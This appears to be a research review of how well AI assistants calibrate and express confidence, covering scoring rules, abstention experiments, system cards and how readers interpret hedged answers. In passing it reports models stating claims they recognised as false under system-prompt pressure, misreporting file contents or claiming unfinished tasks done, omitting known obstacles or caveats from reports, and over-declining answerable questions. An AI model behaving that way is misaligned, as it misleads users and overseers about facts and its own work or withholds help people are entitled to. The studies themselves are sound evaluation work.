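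Advice about a blood test is harder to score. A reply may contain ten claims, nine of them true, and the false one may be trivial or dangerous. Kalai and colleagues note that their scheme ignores the size of an error, and that judging some answers requires context missing from the prompt, such as a drug the woman hasn't mentioned. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without the necessary facts should say with full confidence that it lacks information, or offer a guess with very low confidence.

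Expressing confidence in words seems to be the smaller obstacle. When Wang and colleagues trained RLCR after CalibSFT to express confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", AUROC on the general questions was 0.68, slightly below the 0.71 for percentages. For longer replies, Tan and colleagues cite an approach that attaches a confidence to each sentence and checks each one separately, but a person or system still has to do the checking.

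Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model or a reward model could act as the judge. The scoring rule would then reward an honest estimate of the chance that the judge approves the answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and a fraction $m$ of the wrong ones, the best confidence to state is $p + (1-p)m$. With $p = 0.6$ and a judge that misses half the errors, the model scores best by stating 80%. A proper scoring rule therefore can't correct for a judge that is fooled by plausible mistakes.

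Recorded outcomes, a real-world version of the hindsight feedback described earlier, could replace the judge in some cases. But to train a model to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, a hospital would need records of thousands of patients with slightly raised potassium.

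## How well calibrated current assistants are

Developers could train assistants to state their confidence honestly, but they rarely publish evidence of whether they have succeeded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and system cards (documents describing how a developer tested a new model) of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each family's documents gave results on dozens of tests, but none included a calibration figure. The GPT-4 report had compared calibration before and after post-training, but later releases did not do the same.

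Most of the tests in those reports already mark answers right or wrong, as a calibration score requires, so difficulty doesn't explain the omission. The two researchers present their review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Several of the models now have successors, so the review is better evidence about developers' habits than about any current assistant.

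### What the newest system cards measure

Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, honesty includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. But Anthropic's tests mostly measure related qualities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes several of these tests.

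MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The testers first find out what the model believes, then use a system prompt or a user's message to push it towards saying something else. The score is the share of 904 prompts on which the model did not contradict its belief. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview because it was more willing to follow system prompt instructions to make claims it recognised as false but considered low-harm, such as that the moon landing was faked. A high score would be weak evidence of good calibration, because a model that believes a wrong answer and states it with full confidence still passes.

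Anthropic also had two other models conduct about 4,100 investigations of each Claude model, most of them containing many conversations, and scored the behaviour they found. Mythos 5.1 misreported the contents of files and earlier messages significantly less than previous models, and it less often claimed to have finished a task when it had not. These are useful gains in reliability, but they concern material the model had in front of it, so they don't show how often it is right when it answers from its own knowledge, for example about potassium.

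Anthropic's researchers found limited evidence of a gap between the model's internal and expressed doubt. They examined its internal activity in transcripts that their monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version. In some of them, this activity appeared to represent a caveat as important, but the reply omitted it. Because the transcripts were selected for bad behaviour, they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

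The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains only one test, which measures performance in cases that users flagged. (A hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact.) OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), include the same test. Such a test can show whether a new model does better where older ones visibly failed, but not how often it makes errors in ordinary use. It also misses the mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the ones a calibrated assistant would be most useful for.

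Both versions of GPT-6.2, released in November, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card. A report that leaves out a known obstacle sounds more certain than it should, even if every sentence in it is true.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses dangers such as misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but a model could pass every test for such dangers and still be badly overconfident about blood test results.

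### From a question to a net score

The most informative public test here is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It consists of factual questions on 41 topics of economic or academic interest, which the model must answer without web search. A grader marks each reply as correct (1), incorrect (−1) or an abstention (0), and the net score is the average of these marks.

Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public part of the test. Very different models could get that score, as three invented ones show on 1,000 questions:

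| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 570 | 0 | 430 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Model B | 670 | 100 | 230 | 0.57 | 13% |
| Model C | 785 | 215 | 0 | 0.57 | 21.5% |

Someone who acts on every answer would much prefer Model A, while someone who can easily check answers might prefer Model C. Their net scores are equal because each error loses only one point, which is the right penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%. A threshold of 90% calls for a 9-point penalty, under which Model A would still average 0.57, but Model B would fall to −0.23 and Model C to −1.15.

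The numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are more informative than the net score. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Since the net score barely changed, the additional answers on this test must have been about as likely to be wrong as right. The test's scoring doesn't penalize that, but it would be worse than abstaining for anyone who needs 90% reliability, unless the model marked those answers as doubtful.

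The test ignores stated confidence, so it cannot reward such a mark. Abstention reveals at most the confidence level below which a model declines to answer, while calibration concerns all confidence levels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November, so these figures are also one version old.

### The lowest reported hallucination rate

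*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the same test, AA-Omniscience (version 1.1, updated on 7 November). This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% could be the share of wrong answers among all questions, among the questions it attempted, or among those it failed to answer correctly. The third would measure restraint, meaning how often the model gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. The choice matters little here because, with at least 45% of its answers correct, the model was wrong on at most 4.2% of all questions under any definition, and at most about 8.5% of the answers it attempted were wrong. It must therefore have abstained often, unless it answered nearly every question correctly.

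Voss's article is a secondary account, and it describes the model as unreleased, although *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) had already announced its release on 10 November. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) gives the ranking some support, since it also reports that benchmarks ranked the model least likely to hallucinate. Both the ranking and Martindale's report predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, so neither compares Google's model with its newest rivals.

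The early evidence on hallucination in GPT-6.2 is anecdotal. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's launch-day article, describes developers' complaints that the model was unstable and hallucinated more. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's general capability index. First-day complaints are weak evidence of an error rate, but a model can be more capable and also hallucinate more often.

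### What has improved since 2025

Abstention seems to have changed most. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives results for two 2025 versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The August version was right 46% of the time and wrong 49%, so it abstained about 5% of the time. The October version was right 44% of the time and wrong 52%. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, their net scores would have been −0.03 and −0.08.

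SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a model that answers half the questions wrong and one that answers at most 4.2% wrong probably behave differently when they don't know the answer. The best current models appear able to abstain on factual questions far more than GPT-5 did. Progress is uneven, though, since abstention fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

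Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6. But fewer errors do not by themselves improve calibration. If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while its confidence rises from 90% to 100%, the gap is still 10 points, and the remaining errors are harder to spot.

It is much less clear whether calibration itself has improved. The experiments described earlier that directly measured stated confidence used older models, such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, so they are a poor guide to GPT-6.2. The abstention and hallucination figures for newer models don't measure calibration error, so they cannot show whether answers that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 gives with 90% stated confidence are correct nine times in ten.

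### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting contests test confidence more directly. Every entrant must give a probability, nobody can have memorised the outcome, and events decide who was right.

Brier scores from forecasting contests are comparable only when the questions are the same. Suppose 10% of the events in one contest occur. A forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without being able to tell one event from another. In a contest where half the events occur, saying 50% every time scores 0.25. A model with a score of 0.12 would have done worse than the constant forecast in the first contest and much better in the second. Skilled human forecasters answering the same questions provide a more demanding standard, since their accuracy shows how much could be known in advance.

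None of the figures above shows how the assistants of November 2026 compare with such forecasters, and a contest between earlier models would not settle it. A win would not prove better calibration either, because a forecaster can also improve its Brier score by knowing more. Contest results are also hard to apply to ordinary use, because contestants are asked for a probability and the woman with the blood test didn't ask for one. An assistant that forecasts very well on request might still tell her flatly that she can wait.

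### From exam questions to a user's own case

Even if a developer published an excellent calibration score, it would apply only to the mix of questions in the test, and the same model could score worse on a different mix.

Suppose an assistant gives 90% confidence both on textbook questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and on questions that depend on a missing fact about the user, which it gets right 70% of the time. On an exam with 80% textbook questions, its accuracy at that confidence level is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which is perfect calibration. If only 20% of users' questions are like the textbook ones, its accuracy falls to 75% while its stated confidence stays at 90%, and this gap does not show up in its published score.

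Exam writers try to include everything needed for an answer, but people asking about themselves often can't. The woman may not know that a drug she takes affects potassium. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous or incomplete question from uncertainty caused by the model's own ignorance. The usual calibration measures don't distinguish between them, although they call for different responses. More training or a search could fix the model's ignorance, but neither will show which drugs she takes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining in such cases. In a conversation it would often be better to ask, but a test with single questions gives no credit for asking.

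The product may also differ from the model tested. AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, but assistants in use can often look things up. Safeguards can also change which model replies. In Anthropic's tests of the full system, Fable 5.1 handed over to Claude Opus 5 when a biology safeguard was triggered, and a calibration score for Fable 5.1 would not apply to Opus 5's replies. An ordinary question about a blood test probably wouldn't trigger the safeguard, but the user still has no calibration score for the whole system.

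Length adds to the problem because a long reply makes several claims of unequal importance. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 generation, shows one way to score such replies. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The average response had 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, around 29% of responses would contain at least one, and most of those responses would contain only minor errors.

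A single confidence for a whole reply could mean that every claim is right or only that the reply contains no major error. An assistant would need to be about 98.6% sure of each of 7.5 independent claims to be 90% sure that all of them are right. Being 90% sure that the reply contains no major error is a much easier standard to meet. Whether "90% sure" is calibrated depends on which of the two it means, and the person reading the reply is unlikely to know.

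A reply can give the wrong weight to claims that are all true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on open-ended scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. The model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. For example, it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. This was a judgment about the quality of its work, not a measured gap between confidence and accuracy, but scoring answers question by question would miss this kind of failure. An assistant could likewise list every common cause of raised potassium correctly and give too little prominence to the one that should send the woman to hospital that night.

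## Decision quality, and when miscalibration spoils a choice

Whether a miscalibrated answer does harm depends on how someone uses it. Decision quality is how well a choice serves the chooser's aims, given what they could have known at the time.

Suppose the woman with the blood test goes to bed without calling the night line and feels fine on Monday. If one in fifty people with her result come to serious harm over a weekend, and the call would have taken ten minutes, she made a poor decision and was lucky. If she had called and learned that nothing was wrong, she would have lost ten minutes but decided well. "Could have known" also covers facts she could easily have looked up. If the leaflet for one of her pills warns about potassium, ignoring it makes her choice worse, even if she reasoned sensibly from everything else.

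The accuracy and calibration of an assistant's answers don't determine the quality of a choice based on them. Being right 98% of the time isn't enough if the cases the assistant gets wrong are emergencies. A reader who treats a perfectly calibrated estimate of 75% as a yes can make a bad choice, though even a badly calibrated 95% can lead to a good one.

### The action threshold

Suppose that acting on an answer gains 1 if the answer is right and costs $H$ if it is wrong, while not acting gains and costs nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, acting gains on average

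$$p - (1-p)H = (1+H)\,(p - t), \qquad t = \frac{H}{1+H}.$$

Acting is better than not acting only when $p$ is above the action threshold $t$. The arithmetic is the same as for the grading penalty $t/(1-t)$, but here the consequences for the chooser set the threshold. For the woman, acting means going to bed. She saves a phone call if the assistant is right, and waiting when she shouldn't would be $H$ times as bad as making the call.

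Suppose a model states 95% confidence, but only 75% of answers like this one are right. Acting on a right answer gains 1, and acting on a wrong one loses $H$. If $H$ is 9, acting is worthwhile only above a threshold of 90% confidence, so someone who believes the model will act, and will lose 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 = 1.5 on average. If $H$ is 1, the threshold is 50%, and acting gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. The person in the low-stakes case would also have acted on a calibrated 75%, so the overconfidence didn't change their decision.

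Miscalibration changes a choice between acting and not acting only when the threshold lies between the true probability and the stated one. Underconfidence can do this too. If the model states 75% when the true probability is 95%, a person with a threshold of 90% holds back and misses an average gain of 0.5. But holding back forgoes a gain of at most 1, while acting wrongly can lose up to $H$, so overconfidence is the greater danger when $H$ is large. When the advice is the cautious option, such as "go to hospital tonight", a mistake may cost only a taxi fare and the threshold may be as low as 1%, so overconfidence rarely matters.

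Miscalibration can do harm even in the low-stakes case if the person can check the answer before acting. Suppose a check lowers the payoff by 0.1 and shows for certain whether the answer is right. At the true accuracy of 75%, checking yields 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 from acting at once. Someone who believes the stated 95% expects 0.85 from checking and 0.9 from acting at once, so they skip the check and lose 0.15 on average. When checking is possible, acting unchecked is best only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right, and that threshold lies between the true 75% and the stated 95%.

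### Why errors near certainty matter most

As the stakes rise, the threshold approaches 100%. It is 90% when $H$ is 9, 99% when $H$ is 99, and 99.9% when $H$ is 999. A small error in a very high probability can then do more damage than a large error in a lower one.

| Cost of being wrong, $H$ | Threshold | Stated confidence | True probability | Average result of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 75% | +0.5 |
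| 9 | 90% | 95% | 75% | −1.5 |
| 500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99% | −4.0 |

The gap in the last row is less than one percentage point. If every answer had that gap, ECE would be 0.009, which looks excellent, while the gap in the other two rows would give 0.20. ECE gives a percentage point the same weight at every confidence level, but for someone with a great deal to lose, the risk of disaster is ten times higher at 99% than at 99.9%.

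ECE can also miss miscalibration at high confidence. With 15 groups of equal width, every confidence above about 93% falls into one group, where overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. Small samples can also hide overconfidence. If a model assigns 99.9% confidence to answers that are right 99% of the time, a test with 100 such answers has a 37% chance of containing no errors.

Some models give nearly every answer a probability above 99%, as in Yaldiz and colleagues' samples. A person who needs a probability of 50% to act and one who needs 99% would then act on almost the same answers.

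### What calibration guarantees

A person who knows only a perfectly calibrated assistant's stated confidence does best, on average, by treating it as the true probability. Of the answers the assistant gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, so using 80% as the probability gives the correct average payoff for each possible action over those answers. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts its numbers, whatever their payoffs, could do better by consistently swapping one action for another.

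The chooser also learns in advance how much loss to expect. Zhao, Kim and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) that this matters when the chooser sees outcomes late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients.

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much a given error can worsen decisions. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which the error does no harm. A forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would make the same choice every day with the correct probabilities.

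Miscalibration might hurt other people who use the same forecasts, so Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss as the largest average loss that miscalibration could cause in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE. A very low ECE therefore keeps this loss small for everyone whose payoffs are between 0 and 1.

The protection weakens as the stakes grow, because the possible loss grows in proportion to the payoffs. For a choice between acting and not acting, it can reach nearly $(1+H)$ times the ECE. An assistant that always claims certainty and is right 98% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02, but with $H$ at 999, acting on its answers loses 19 on average, when the most anyone can gain is 1.

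Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration* that a good Brier score is no substitute for calibration. In their example, half of the events in a long series happen. One forecaster says 50% every time and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another always says 0% or 100%, is right 80% of the time, and has a better score of 0.20. Before each event, a person must bet on whether it will happen. Betting yes wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while betting no wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong.

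Someone who trusts the 50% forecasts always bets that the event will happen and earns 0.4 per bet on average. Someone who trusts the better-scoring forecaster earns only 0.3, because they bet against events forecast at 0%, which happen a fifth of the time. Relabelling that forecaster's 0% as 20% and its 100% as 80% would raise the average to 0.4, because both numbers are above this bet's 10% threshold and the person would always bet that the event will happen.

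Kleinberg and colleagues propose judging forecasts by the most that anyone with bounded payoffs could lose by trusting them instead of using only the overall frequency of events. They prove that this loss is at most four times the calibration error. It can be zero even when calibration is poor, as in Hu and Wu's example of a forecaster who says 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. Trusting those forecasts is never worse than using the overall frequency, but someone who had noticed the pattern could do better.

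### What it leaves open

Calibration protects people from misplaced trust, but it doesn't ensure that forecasts are useful. With $H$ at 9, if an assistant correctly states 70% for every answer, its users never have reason to act and gain nothing. If another assistant with the same overall accuracy correctly states 95% for half its answers and 45% for the rest, its users act on the first half and gain 0.5 each time. That averages 0.25 per question, all of it due to discrimination.

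The usual kind of calibration, which concerns only the model's top answer, is also enough for only some choices. Zhao and colleagues prove that it gives both benefits, the best choice and a correct estimate of the loss, for people who must either accept the answer or say "I don't know", and who lose the same amount from every mistake. In many medical choices, some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose a model is 90% sure that each of two skin lesions is an ordinary mole. For one lesion, the other 10% is spread over harmless conditions, and for the other it is all melanoma. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary removal, a doctor should remove only the second lesion, but the model's confidence in its top answer is 90% for both.

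Zhao and colleagues tested this problem on a public collection of skin images, using a model that sorted lesions into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy. They imagined a hospital deciding whether to treat each patient, and assigned a high loss to leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss to unnecessary treatment. The hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the model's probabilities implied. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities to give correct average losses for every decision problem with a limited number of actions, after which the expected and actual losses almost matched. In a wider test with 500 randomly generated sets of losses, the choices improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a more accurate estimate of the losses to expect.

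The guarantee holds on average, over everyone who receives the same forecast. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a promise to the hospital that can't be passed on to each patient. The guarantee also holds only if the chooser relies on the forecast alone. If the woman knows she has weak kidneys and the assistant doesn't, its 98% may be calibrated over all the people who ask and still be far too high for her.

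Calibration is also hard to verify. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure of calibration error can both cap the loss of everyone who acts on the exact forecasts and approach zero as the sample from a perfectly calibrated forecaster grows. If every forecast is a slightly different number, each number occurs only once and its event either happens or doesn't, so in hindsight it always looks as though a different action would have been better.

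They propose that users round the forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded number has a track record. They also introduce a measure that caps the loss of people who do roughly this and requires close to the minimum amount of data. An older method, which sorts forecasts into groups of equal width, works best when the number of groups is about the cube root of the number of forecasts. Ten groups would then need about a thousand forecasts, and groups narrow enough to separate 99.8% from 99.9% would need about a billion. Better methods and groups of unequal width would reduce that number, but a person with a threshold of 99.9% would still need far more evidence than one with a threshold of 90%.

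### Do models choose well by their own numbers?

So far a person has set the threshold, but an assistant that replies "it can wait" without giving a probability has in effect set the threshold itself. A good decision-maker would give the same probability whatever the stakes, but require a higher probability before answering when mistakes would do more harm.

In the penalty experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, as it should, but their rate of abstention also stayed flat when it should have risen. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table shows four of the ten models on the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled to the size of the penalty, and never answering would score 0.

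| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit it | Score, model's own choices | Score, threshold applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The last two columns distinguish the loss caused by ignoring stated confidence from the loss that remains when the threshold is applied to it. Most of the remaining loss comes from the confidence being too high. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss came from ignoring its stated confidence. All four models answered nearly everything. Qwen3-Next acted in line with its stated confidence more often than the other three, mainly because its inflated confidence was high enough to justify answering about half the time, more often than the others' was. A model's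 consistency with its own probabilities is therefore a poor test of decision quality when those probabilities are wrong.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, looked for where the process fails. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and short factual questions. The prompt stated a threshold and explained how abstaining would score. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average, and all of them scored worse than if they had never answered. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%.

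The threshold had almost nothing to do with this apparent caution. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined at one threshold and then answered at a higher one, which makes no sense unless its beliefs had changed in between.

Moon then gave the models the probability. The prompt showed a question, the model's own answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, did better on the test with real questions, at 0.46 and 0.31.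 Yet when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points. The small models mostly failed to apply even a probability they were given, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

Stronger models respond more to changes in the stakes. The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a 2025 study of risk-aware decisions, gave models multiple-choice questions with stated scores, ranging from 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one to 1 and −8. According to Moon's summary, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew but fell short of the best policy. They chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

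Models can also be too cautious. Moon reports that in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the confidence threshold for answering was only 10%. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right and the model should have answered them all.

Abstaining helps only if the model declines the right questions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 factual questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Without the option, the model answered 911 correctly. With it, the model abstained on 29% of the questions it had got wrong and 8% of those it had got right, avoiding about 26 errors and giving up about 69 correct answers. Abstaining in this pattern is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is more than about 2.7 times the benefit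 of a right answer. With $H$ at 9, it raises the average result from 0.11 to about 0.28 per question, assuming the answers the model still gives don't change. With $H$ at 99, the average result is far below zero with or without the option, because about 63 wrong answers remain even when the model can abstain.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but Moon found limits to this approach. With confidence recalibrated on the same set of questions, an external threshold of 50% let the small models answer 46% of questions, 71% of them correctly. They had answered only 7% under the "I abstain" instruction. At 75%, the external threshold had no clear advantage. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another with more obscure subjects, the models scored worse at 75% than if they had never answered.

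Training a model to follow thresholds also gave fragile results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but over 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, so this failure may not be general. These are small models answering trivia, and the assistants of late 2026 may not be equally bad. But the experiments show that a high rate of abstention is weak evidence that a model has taken the stakes into account.

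### Choices that turn on values

All of this assumes that an answer is right or wrong and that someone can say how bad a mistake would be. Many consequential choices don't meet these conditions, such as whether to leave a secure job or have an operation that may relieve pain but limit movement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gains and penalties can be subjective outside the tests they used, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that neither confidence nor correctness has a settled definition for open-ended answers.

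The objection is right about the verdict. Suppose an operation has a 75% chance of success, and two patients ask whether to have it. For one, a failure would be as bad as a success would be good, so $H$ is 1 and the operation is a good choice. For the other, a violinist, a failure would be nine times as bad as a success would be good, so $H$ is 9 and the operation is a poor choice. An assistant that tells both of them "Yes, I'm 95% sure you should have it" has assumed a value of $H$ without asking, and changing the 95% to another number would not make the advice right for both.

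But the 75% is a claim about the world that can be well or badly calibrated, and both patients need it. The assistant can estimate how likely each outcome is and leave the patient to judge how good or bad it would be. The patient doesn't need an exact value for $H$. Someone who thinks a failure would be between two and five times as bad as a success would be good has a threshold between 67% and 83%. If the chance of success is 95%, the operation is worthwhile for every threshold in that range, and if it is 50%, the operation is worthwhile for none of them. The patient needs to settle the values more precisely only if the chance of success is between 67% and 83%.

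Unknown options are a harder problem, because the threshold compares acting only with the alternatives someone has thought of. Suppose the woman's $H$ is 9 and the assistant correctly gives a 93% chance that she can wait. Going to bed gains 0.3 on average, so it is better than calling the night line. But if a nearby clinic could repeat the test on Saturday morning, and that option is worth 0.6 to her, her threshold for simply waiting rises from 90% to 96%. Going to bed is then the wrong choice, and she makes it because nobody mentioned the clinic, even though the 93% is perfectly calibrated. Calibration's guarantees cover only the actions being compared, so an assistant can spoil a choice by leaving one out.

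Some choices also change what the chooser wants. A person who moves abroad may come to value things they don't care about now, and whether the move was right depends on when they are asked, before or after. If an assistant says it is 80% sure they should go, there is no agreed fact to check that number against. The assistant can still be calibrated about rents, visas and how many people in a similar position return within two years.

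## How people read an assistant's confidence

An action threshold applies to the probability that the person choosing has in mind, but an assistant that replies in ordinary sentences rarely states a probability. For example, a woman asking about a blood test has to infer it from "Yes, that can wait until Monday."

Suppose the model's internal probability that she can wait is 80%, and that this is perfectly calibrated. If she takes the sentence to mean about 97%, and she needs at least 90% to wait, she goes to bed when she should have called the night line. A calibration test on the internal probabilities would not detect this error, because it arises when the model puts its answer into words, when she interprets those words, or both.

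*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' wording matches their internal confidence. It compared how decisive each claim in a reply sounded, as scored from 0 to 1 by a language model, with how consistently the tested model made the same claim in 20 further replies. Across 16 models and 10 sets of questions, decisiveness and consistency largely failed to match. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only a little, but prompts telling the model to reflect on its own confidence improved the match by up to 61%. The models tested, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old.

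### A plain answer sounds certain

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested how people respond to the confidence an AI expresses. In the study, 25 people saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. They couldn't see the answer and were unlikely to know it, so they had to judge mostly by the AI's tone.

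People relied on answers with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" just as often. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They were split on whether to rely on answers whose openings fell between certainty and doubt.

People read an unhedged answer as confident. As described earlier, assistants seldom hedge unprompted, and many of their unhedged answers are wrong. The experiment probably overstates the effect of tone, since real readers can also judge the content, and looking something up took these participants no effort. But the woman with the blood test is not much better off than they were, because she can't judge the content either.

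### What the model can tell and the reader can't

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave people whole explanations to read. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its reasons, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence:

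| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers' estimates did so only slightly better than chance. Those estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The researchers had picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who trusted the models just as much would have overestimated by less on an easier mix of questions.

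A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting errors (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies). A reply that explains five causes of raised potassium may therefore seem more reliable to the woman than a one-line reply that is right equally often. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible for overconfident explanations, since people tend to prefer detailed ones, but they did not test this.

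The same experiment varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the answers that the multiple-choice participants gave themselves did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a choice only if there is a better alternative, and these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

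### Numbers and highlighting

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, so using a number instead of words does not remove the ambiguity. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels on a reply about a medicine's side effects. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

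In a follow-up experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence or sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy a reply seemed. These effects disappeared once participants learned whether the reply was right. That is reassuring about lasting impressions, but someone deciding whether to call a medical helpline at night must choose before finding out. People were sceptical of the medical replies whichever indicator they saw.

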